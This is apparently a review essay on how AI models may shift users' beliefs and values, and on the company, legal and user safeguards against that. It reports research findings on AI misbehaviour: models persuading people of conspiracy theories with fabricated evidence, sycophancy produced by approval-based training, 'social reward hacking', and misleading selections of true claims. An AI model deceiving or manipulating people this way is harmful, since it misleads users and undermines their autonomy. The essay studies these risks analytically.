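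Carroll and colleagues' examples are invented and use convenient numbers, but they show that each objective can fail, which is all the researchers claim for them. They don't show how often each objective would fail with real users. The objectives that compare a person's path with the one she would have taken without the AI are also hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows who Anna would have become without her assistant. The model has no direct way to record what she wants to happen to her own values, such as a wish to become more patient or never to lose her faith.

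Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best action can work when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic about building assistants that behave acceptably. People help friends through changes in values without having a theory of how to do it. The comparison is encouraging, but a friend is usually accountable to other friends and can't run the same experiment on a million people.

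### Governing the process

Later proposals focus more on how people change than on which self should do the scoring. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which shifts in people's moral preferences an AI should follow. The AI should update if Anna judges a case differently today because she has thought harder about it, but average out the variation if her answers just vary from day to day. The right statistical method depends on why her answers changed, which the answers alone may not reveal.

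Kanwal and Tran go further and treat alignment as the task of regulating AI's influence on how preferences develop. They want people's values to stay coherent, rest on good information and hold up when people reflect on them. They also want limits on manipulation, and they want AI to leave people more able to act when they are uncertain. Combining these criteria avoids relying on any one test, but each still has its weaknesses. AI's influence can itself lead people to endorse a value on reflection, and requiring coherence could count against any sudden conversion, including an honest one.

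In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) focus on the relationship between a user and her AI. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting an AI to a person's goals while accounting for how the two influence each other. A close relationship can change both what the user wants and how she judges what she gets, so neither her goals nor her feedback gives the AI a fixed target. The failure they fear most is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to get longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. They think it may be most worrying when neither the AI nor the user intends it.

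They identify three conflicts within a person, all of which arise in Anna's case. Her assistant can comfort her now or challenge her for the sake of who she may become. It can help her decide what she believes, but the more it helps, the harder it is to say that the decision was hers. And it can lead her to a congregation or take the place of one. If she discusses God only with her assistant, she depends on it for both her faith and her company, and lacks the friends she would make by praying with other people, who would notice if something were wrong.

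To judge such cases, Kirk and colleagues use three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and connection with other people. These needs give designers something to measure besides satisfaction, but they favour some ways of life over others. Someone who values obedience to God above running her own life could reasonably object to a standard that counts her loss of autonomy as harm. Kirk and colleagues accept that, in practice, legitimate change is still hard to distinguish from undue influence. They call for studies of real relationships between people and AI over time, and for tools that help users notice patterns they would reject on reflection.

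## Safeguards built into models and applied by companies

A company that wanted to stop its assistant from steering Anna unfairly could restrict what the model claims, train it to follow rules about manipulation, test it on volunteers before release, or change the product around it. Restricting false claims has the best experimental evidence, but it protects beliefs much better than values, because a person's values can shift without anyone telling her anything false.

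### Telling a model to be accurate

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and immediately after the conversation. An AI fact-checker judged 91% of the theories false.

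Three of the four experiments used GPT-4o, first with its safeguards removed, then in its standard form, and then with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models that were allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief after arguments for the theory (points) | Fall in belief after arguments against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
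|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them. Its standard safeguards made little difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. However, large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory. Among people who talked with the version without safeguards, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

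The accuracy instruction cut the rise in belief by more than half and left the corrections about as effective as before. It worked partly by making the model less likely to argue for the theory. In 14.8% of conversations the model didn't do so, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, belief rose by about 7.6 points, 64% of the rise with the standard version. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, but by these figures those conversations account for only about half of it.

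GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved this way without the instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. A developer can therefore build this resistance into a capable model, though the other three models lacked it.

### Misleading people with true claims

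A rule requiring accuracy applies to individual claims, so it can't stop a model from choosing true claims that together give a false impression. In the most accurate quarter of conversations with standard GPT-4o, arguments for a theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points.

If Anna suspects that a drug company is hiding a cure, a model could truthfully tell her that the company once concealed the results of a trial, that it earns billions from a treatment patients take for life, and that it bought a small rival and closed the rival's laboratory. Every claim would pass a fact-check, even though the model left out the many other laboratories that are looking for a cure and would profit from finding one. To catch the omission, a checker would have to compare the whole conversation with the wider evidence, and somebody would have to decide which missing facts mattered.

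Values are even harder to protect with fact-checking. If an assistant tells Anna five true stories about people who flourished after leaving home, a fact-checker has no false claims to remove. There is also no agreed body of evidence on whether she should put her career first.

Corrections come later, when the person already holds the belief. Costello and colleagues told participants that an AI had misled them when it argued for a theory, then used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. That is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes. A belief someone has held for a year and discussed with friends may be harder to shift. Someone also has to notice that the original conversation was misleading and then reach the person who had it.

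People may be more careful about what they pass on than about what they believe. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after talking with the AI. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of participants who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by less than 9 points with every model. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs that an AI creates in private conversations may spread less than corrections.

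### Rules for how a model should behave

Companies' written rules for their models cover general conduct as well as false claims. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training examples. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

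The table compares the two documents. The details of OpenAI's revision come from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The wording on manipulation comes from an earlier version that CSDN reposted, but Mowshowitz reports that the revision left these "red-line" principles unchanged.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
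|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | OpenAI will not allow large-scale or targeted manipulation with its models, or their use to undermine human autonomy | Claude should influence people only through evidence, sound arguments, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant |
| Autonomy | The model can help people reflect, but should not treat its guess about their eventual decision as a decision they have made | Claude should encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views |
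| Contested questions | The model should be objective unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective | Claude should keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself by default, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request |

If Anna asks whether she was selfish to turn down a job in her home town, OpenAI's rules allow the model to point out something she might later regret, such as seeing less of her parents, but it should leave the decision to her. It also shouldn't favour her career merely because it expects her to want that. Claude should behave in much the same way. Askell and Carlsmith add a reason for this restraint that applies to any popular assistant. It talks with so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

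The constitution comes closer to dealing with misleading selections of true claims. It tells Claude not to create false impressions even through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". It also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling the person how it is trying to influence her, or expects her to be upset if she found out. Stealth persuasion would fail this test, but a slant that Claude is unaware of would pass, because Claude isn't trying to influence anyone.

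Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Outsiders can identify a broken rule more easily than they can check a model's judgement. But no list of rules could specify how often an assistant may praise a user's ambition before the praise becomes pressure, so handling slow influence seems to require judgement.

Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training may fall short of the constitution. The constitution forbids businesses to have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 tried to promote conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations when Costello and colleagues told it to and allowed it to invent evidence. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o tried almost every time and GPT-5.2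 only about a fifth of the time. A company's published rules are therefore a poor guide to how an untested model will behave.

### Measuring political even-handedness

Companies test for political slant by giving a model matching requests from opposite sides. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one essay supporting a carbon tax and another opposing it. Another model then judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused either request. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94% for even-handedness.

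OpenAI had published a different test a month earlier. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for signs of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side or amplifying the user's emotional language. OpenAI's models stayed close to neutral on calm questions and showed more bias on emotionally charged ones. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies showed political bias, which could still be up to 100,000 in every billion.

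In both tests, the answers were graded by the company's own model, which could share the slant it was meant to detect. Both tests also used mostly openly political requests. The assistant in the basic income trial could have done well on such a test because it put its hints in answers to everyday questions about work and money.

Political balance is also weak evidence that a model is neutral about values that both camps share. A model could write equally good essays for the left and the right while advising every user to put work before family. Researchers could test for such preferences with pairs of personal dilemmas. In one version, Anna has a job offer in a distant city and her parents want her to stay. In the other, she already lives in that city and has a job offer near her parents. If the model recommended the distant city in both versions, and did the same across hundreds of similar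 pairs, it would be favouring independence from family over closeness.

### Tests and thresholds before release

Some companies also decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. It covers models so good at manipulation that someone could misuse them to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory in March 2026, when it described a method for testing models on people.

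The experiments had 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. They worked as follows:

1. Researchers measure each participant's attitude to a question.
2. They randomly assign her to a condition without AI, to a model that has no explicit instruction to manipulate, or to a model that has one.
3. They measure her attitude again and give her an opportunity to act on it.
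4. They survey her about the experience and explain the study.

The method measures efficacy, meaning how well a model changes minds and behaviour, and propensity, meaning how often it tries to manipulate. The difference matters for choosing a safeguard. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts to manipulate people, but makes an attempt in only one conversation in 1,000, would pose little risk to ordinary users. Someone who could instruct it to manipulate every time would still have a powerful tool. Training the model not to manipulate reduces its propensity, but may not reduce its efficacy if someone later removes the training.

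The models were most manipulative when explicitly instructed to be, according to a summary by Endigest, a service that condenses technical posts. They were least effective on health, and success in one subject didn't predict success in another. This makes it hard to rely on a single test of manipulation, because results on health or finance can't show how effective a model would be on an untested subject, such as what a person owes her parents. A threshold based on severe harm could also miss a small influence that builds up over ten years, because no single conversation would look dangerous.

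In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks in its Preparedness Framework, its plan for catastrophic risks. It kept biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI self-improvement. Persuasion had been one of the four risks in the first version, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o "medium" on persuasion but "low" on the other three.

OpenAI explained that the revised framework covers only severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It judged that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address persuasion by banning political manipulation with its products, investigating influence operations and continuing to study how models persuade and form relationships.

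OpenAI had some reason to remove the persuasion category. A small shift in opinion is much less serious than a biological attack, and investigators can catch propagandists whom tests of the model would miss. But bans and investigations mostly address misuse by outsiders after release. The company can't use them to find out whether its own assistant is changing its users, and when it removed the category, it also dropped a commitment to measure persuasion before each major release. A slow change in people's values would probably never meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, however many people it affected, because it needn't injure anyone or cost any money.

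### Limiting attachment

To limit users' attachment, a company can also make its assistant encourage a relationship with them less. It can do this through training, rules, or a steering vector that adjusts the model's internal activity. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models about equally helpful, so a more reserved assistant needn't be less useful.

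The constitution takes a similar approach. Claude should be "engaging" only in the way that a trusted friend is, and if someone relies on it for emotional support, it should also show that it cares about them having other support. Claude may let people depend on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. That standard is sensible for someone who wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming, but it is less reliable for Anna, who has done much of her reflecting with the assistant's help.

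Competition makes these limits hard to keep. The friendlier models made a better first impression in Kirk's trial, so a company that tones down its assistant may lose new users to a rival that doesn't. The experiment on flood barriers also showed that a reserved assistant isn't necessarily less persuasive. Limiting attachment could still protect people from emotional pressure to stay, but it can't replace safeguards against persuasion.

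### Letting users see and edit memory

Memory controls let people change what an assistant uses to personalise its replies. ChatGPT, for example, lets people read and delete the facts it has saved about them. If Anna found "career comes first" on the list, she could remove it or add that she isn't sure. That might keep the assistant from treating something she said at 22 as a permanent instruction.

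Deleting the record could also make the assistant less persuasive, because it would no longer have data on which arguments had worked on Anna. But no trial has tested whether people who can edit an assistant's memory are harder to influence.

The controls work only if people use them and the list of saved facts is complete. Since 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on earlier conversations that don't appear in that list. A model can also infer a great deal from the current conversation, no matter what Anna has deleted.

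Under the updated Model Spec, the model should not generalise too far from a user's history or let it override her current request. But Mowshowitz reports that the model should use what it knows about her "silently or naturally" where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but she may not notice when an old remark has affected the advice she gets. A button that showed which memories had shaped an answer would help. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), personalisation also couldn't override any principle stronger than a guideline.

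### Training on more than approval

Developers can address flattery at its source by changing what the model learns from. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* argues that a flattering system "is doing what it was designed to do". Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, also criticises training that optimises for people's short-term preferences. The new Model Spec warns against optimising for "immediate approval", but a rule against flattery will have limited effect if the rest of training keeps rewarding it.

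Giving approval less weight may not be enough. In the earlier example, users' mild preference for agreement produced a model that agreed 98% of the time when the penalty for departing from the original model was weak. If the company bases half of the score on approval and half on accuracy, and agreeable and critical replies are equally accurate, the advantage of agreeing is halved, but the model still agrees 88% of the time. To bring the rate back to the original 50%, the other half of the score would have to penalise agreement as strongly as approval rewards it, for example by marking down replies that leave out the other person's side of a quarrel.

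Collecting ratings later would also help, since the friendly models in Kirk's trial lost much of their lead in appeal over the month. But by then the assistant may have changed what the user approves of. A company could reduce this problem by asking users for ratings after they have gone a few weeks without the assistant, or by measuring things other than approval, such as whether Anna has repaired a quarrel or can explain her cousin's view fairly. These measurements take longer and cost more to collect than a thumbs-up, and someone has to decide which outcomes count as good.

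### Who can avoid the rules and who writes them

These safeguards don't bind someone who runs a model on their own computer. The AI Security Institute and its partners showed that extra training can make a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Someone running such a model can leave out the accuracy instruction, ignore the published rules and skip the tests. Company safeguards would still protect people who use the main assistants.

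Companies also gain influence by writing the rules. A rule that favours independent thinking suits Anna better than it suits someone who believes she should defer to her elders or her church. Askell and Carlsmith accept that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral", and aim for judgements that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable with. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI, in its latest revision, removed the separate sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and described such changes as retiring style guidance. OpenAI made that choice for everyone who uses its model, whether or not it was a mistake.

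Publishing the rules lets outsiders object to them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promised not to use its own system messages, the background instructions that users normally don't see, to compromise the model's objectivity. Outsiders would have trouble checking this without access to those messages. The wording of Anthropic's constitution for Claude goes further, telling Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic writes the constitution, trains Claude on it and can revise it.

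## Law, public institutions and what users can do

Companies can change or drop their own safeguards, so lasting protection may depend on law and on what people outside the companies can check. The European Union bans some manipulative AI. California, other American states and China have narrower rules for chatbots that people treat as companions. These laws deal mainly with deception, crises and dependence, and would do little about a slow change in someone's values.

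### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI that manipulates people in harmful ways. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
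3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose Anna lives in Ireland. For two years, her assistant illustrates its career advice with true stories about people who flourished after leaving home, and hardly mentions anyone who was glad they stayed. At 24 she turns down the job in her home town because she has come to think she owes her parents less. The first condition clearly holds, but each of the others would be harder to prove.

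**The technique.** A regulator could argue that the assistant used a banned technique even though it told no lies. The guidelines say that under EU consumer law even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. Their examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people miss the rest. They also mention influence on a person's "value- and opinion-formation" that she is unaware of. The regulator wouldn't have to prove intent, because the ban covers systems that learn to manipulate people during training on human feedback. However, incidental manipulation isn't covered if the company has taken appropriate precautions. The company could reply that its model talks about ambition because ambitious young people ask it for career advice.

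**The distorted decision.** The regulator would have to show that the assistant substantially reduced Anna's ability to make an informed choice, and that she would otherwise have chosen differently. Anna had two years to think and could have asked for the opposing arguments at any time. Suppose 30 in 100 users like her turn down a job near home, compared with 25 in 100 users of an assistant without the slant. If the slant never led anyone to accept a job they would otherwise have turned down, it changed the decision of 5 of those 30, so the chance that it changed Anna's is about 17%.

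A regulator might rely on the five extra refusals, because the guidelines require only a plausible or reasonably likely causal link and the ban also protects groups. But each arm of a trial would need about 1,250 people, all facing such a choice, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

**Significant harm** is probably the hardest condition to meet. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which broader harm to society can make worse. They do not list a change in someone's values. Anna likes her new life and may earn more. Harm to other people also counts, but her parents' disappointment would hardly qualify.

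The ban is better suited to cases of emotional dependence. The guidelines say that psychological harm can build up over time, and give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicidal behaviour. A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social and economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but not proof that someone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The guidelines mention that exploitative services could shape children's values.

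Regulators have little experience with these bans, which took effect in February 2025 but became enforceable only on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states saw no need to change the list of banned practices, partly because there were no practical cases to learn from.

Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office is now responsible for assistants whose provider also made the underlying model, national authorities handle most others, and people can file complaints online (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The first test of enforcement concerns incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The newest bans took effect in December 2026 and cover sexual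 images (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). It is still unknown how the authorities would treat gradual persuasion.

### Laws on companion chatbots

The best-known American law on companion bots is the California Legislature's *CA SB243*. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares it with similar laws in 11 other states. China issued rules in April 2026 for AI services that simulate a human personality in continuous emotional interaction, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

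In the table, "draft" marks requirements from an earlier version of China's rules, as described in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

| | California's SB 243 | Other US states | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force in New York and Hawaii; nine more start in 2027 | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| Disclosure | Users must learn that they are talking to AI | The same; Washington also requires providers to stop chatbots from claiming to be human | Users must learn that they are talking to AI (draft) |
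| Minors | Break reminder at least every three hours; measures against sexual content | Mostly measures against sexual content, and parental controls | No content that encourages unsafe behaviour or harmful habits, or triggers extreme emotions |
| Dependence | Break reminders for minors | Mostly measures against emotional manipulation and dependence in minors | Break prompt after two hours; easy ways to leave (draft) |

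All 12 American laws also require companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Connecticut goes further than most to protect minors, forbidding companies to offer them a companion bot that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions. In California, people harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm ZwillGen. China relies more on official review. Companies must assess a service's safety and report to the authorities before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

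American states are still adding rules on chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 state chatbot bills this year. In September, California's governor signed further bills that, among other things, limit children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). In October, New York banned some chatbot behaviour with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

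Break reminders may help a teenager who talks to a chatbot all night, but they wouldn't affect most long-term relationships with an assistant. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more attached to friendly models from using them only five to ten minutes a day, so they would never have seen a reminder that appears after three hours.

The American laws would give Anna little protection. Most cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship with the user, and their rules on dependence mainly protect minors. An assistant could tell users it is an AI, refer people in crisis to a helpline, and still favour careers over families in every example it gives.

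### Labels and warnings

Telling people that a message comes from AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read policy messages with a label saying the author was an AI or a human, or with no label. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people's attitudes changed, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

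People can think less of a message because it is labelled as AI and still be influenced by it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author instead of a human one. In another, people rated a source as less competent once they knew it was AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. In a conversation, a label might even make AI more persuasive, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think their partner is a machine.

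Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them works better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may emphasise one side. The model then argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

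The first experiment covered housing policy, and its measure included a choice of which charity should receive $100. The warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points. The second experiment covered 15 political questions, including whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties, which is close to a question about values. In this experiment, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. A more specific warning, which also revealed what the model would argue for, reduced it by 3.5 points, so revealing the model's position added little, if anything.

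Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, but the true share could be lower or higher. Their combined estimate in points is a reduction of 2.1, only about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift among people who saw no warning. The two calculations presumably weight the experiments differently. But some of the 8.4-point shift may be ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale, which no warning could prevent, so the warnings may have removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

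The warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which suggests that it didn't make them suspicious of everything. But every conversation was an attempt to persuade them, so the experiments didn't test whether a warned person would still accept a fair and accurate correction. Participants also answered straight after a single conversation, whereas someone who sees the same warning every day may stop reading it.

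Warning people about the biased writing assistants described earlier didn't remove the assistants' influence, perhaps because the suggestions didn't look like an opponent's arguments. Warnings about a gradual slant in an assistant's examples would have the same problem.

### Learning to resist

Resistance training builds on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. As with a vaccine, people first meet a weakened version of an argument and practise answering it, which better prepares them for the full version. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a review of many studies that found robust effects, including some protection against arguments the training hadn't covered. It also describes a field experiment that showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos demonstrating tricks such as emotional language, false choices and scapegoating.

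These lessons don't match the way AI usually persuades. In the British experiments, models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts, most of them true, and a person trained to notice scapegoating would find none. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* argues that people need to experience AI's failures as well as hear about them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment in which people role-play the training of a language model. A lesson better suited to AI persuasion might give Anna seven accurate reports about a policy and ask her to work out which three are missing.

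Training can protect a bad value as well as a good one. If Anna had learned at 19 to rebut every argument for putting her own projects first, she might have been equally hard to persuade that fish matter. It seems better to teach people to look for what is missing than to defend a particular view.

Users can do some of this themselves, though nobody has tested whether the following habits protect people's values:

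- Anna could write down what she thinks about a big decision before she asks the assistant.
- She could tell it to make the best case for the choice she is leaning against, and answer its points instead of letting them pass.
- Once a year she could describe what matters most to her, without help, and compare the result with earlier years.
- She could discuss important decisions with people who knew her before she had the assistant, and who don't use the same one.

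The yearly note would show her that something had changed, but not why. These habits take effort, so the people who depend most on an assistant may be the least likely to keep them up.

### Audits, data and rival assistants

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required regular independent audits of companion chatbots, with a public summary of the results, according to an analysis for the state legislature. The audits would have checked whether companies followed the bill's rules, but not whether chatbots changed their users. The enacted law does not require these audits.

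To find out whether an assistant changes values, auditors would need volunteers who use it for at least a year. They could randomly assign half to the company's normal assistant and half to a version designed to vary its examples and sources. Afterwards both groups would answer Schwartz's questionnaire and judge dilemmas they had never discussed with the assistant. About 1,570 people in each group would have to finish for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The basic income trial shows that researchers can recruit for a study this large.

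Companies could make such research cheaper by sharing data on how they release new models. If a company gave a new version to a random tenth of its users six months before everyone else, researchers could survey both groups and measure what the version had changed. Researchers used the spread of Globo's signal in a similar way to study Brazilian soap operas. They would need to know who received which version, but not to read anyone's conversations. To look for a slant in the conversations, they could have the company run their analysis on its own computers and return only totals. Someone independent would have to check that the company ran it on the complete records.

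Competition among assistants would reduce their combined effect on average opinion if their leanings differed. Suppose each of four assistants shifts its users' average opinion by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. If their market shares are equal and their leanings are independent, the standard deviation of the shift in the whole population's average is 1 point (2 ÷ √4). If one assistant has 70% of the market and the others have 10% each, it is 1.4 points. Assistants trained on similar text probably lean in similar directions, which would reduce the benefit of competition.

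But competition also rewards flattery. A right to move stored memories to a rival assistant would make it easier for users to leave, but memories such as "career comes first" would move with them.

A second assistant could check the first. In the earlier example, Anna became 77% confident in a policy because her assistant left out three unfavourable reports. If another assistant found two of them, her confidence would fall to 60%, closer to the 50% that the full set justifies. A checker with the same leanings might miss the same three reports, so it should come from a different company and ideally have different training. It would also have to see her private conversations. A question of values has no list of missing reports, but a checker could still point out that every story she had heard ended with someone leaving home.

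### AI as a mediator

AI can also help groups of people discuss a question with one another. Tessler et al. (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 participants. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

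1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the top drafts.
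5. People rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The system then produces revised drafts, and people vote again.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The reward model has a similar role to the one in the British persuasion experiments, but it selects for a statement everyone can accept instead of a reply that will move one person in a chosen direction.

More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people only shared opinions. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minority views somewhat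 more weight. These results concern positions on particular questions, so they don't show that anyone's values changed.

Whoever designs the mediator decides what counts as a fair compromise. Suppose four people rate draft A at 6, 6, 6 and 2 out of 7, and draft B at 5, 5, 5 and 4. Draft A wins if the system adds up the scores (20 against 19) or counts how many people prefer each draft. Draft B wins if the system goes by the least satisfied person's score (4 against 2). The Habermas Machine uses rankings, which avoids comparing how strongly different people feel and gives them less to gain by exaggerating.

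Critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an argument by a researcher named Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. A discussion may be good if it helps a group understand its disagreement better, even if nobody changes their mind. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool closer to this ideal. During divisive political conversations, it suggested ways to rephrase messages, which people could accept, edit or ignore. The partners of people who used the tool found the conversations better, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but nobody's policy positions changed.

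People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Participants also need time, because they still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people would miss the discussion that might have changed their minds, and a representative that misunderstood someone could settle a question for them without their noticing.

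Deliberation may be most useful for deciding how assistants should behave. For example, a group of parents, teachers and teenagers could discuss how an AI tutor should explain why children ought to share their toys. Their answer would have more public backing than one a company chose alone. Someone other than the tutor's company should provide the mediator.

### The case against regulating influence

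A law broad enough to cover the true stories Anna heard could also cover novels, sermons and charity appeals. To enforce it, an official would have to decide how many stories about happy people who stayed at home make a fair selection. That depends on how much family and work matter, which Anna is supposed to decide for herself.

The EU ban avoids much of this problem because it is narrow. In its guidelines, the European Commission says the bans should be read narrowly, partly because breaking them carries the highest fines. It excludes lawful persuasion from the bans and says that advertising is not manipulative in itself. But even a narrow ban can discourage lawful speech. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, so its lawyers might prefer an assistant that refuses to discuss religion at all. A believer who wanted help with her doubts would then lose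 a valuable source of it.

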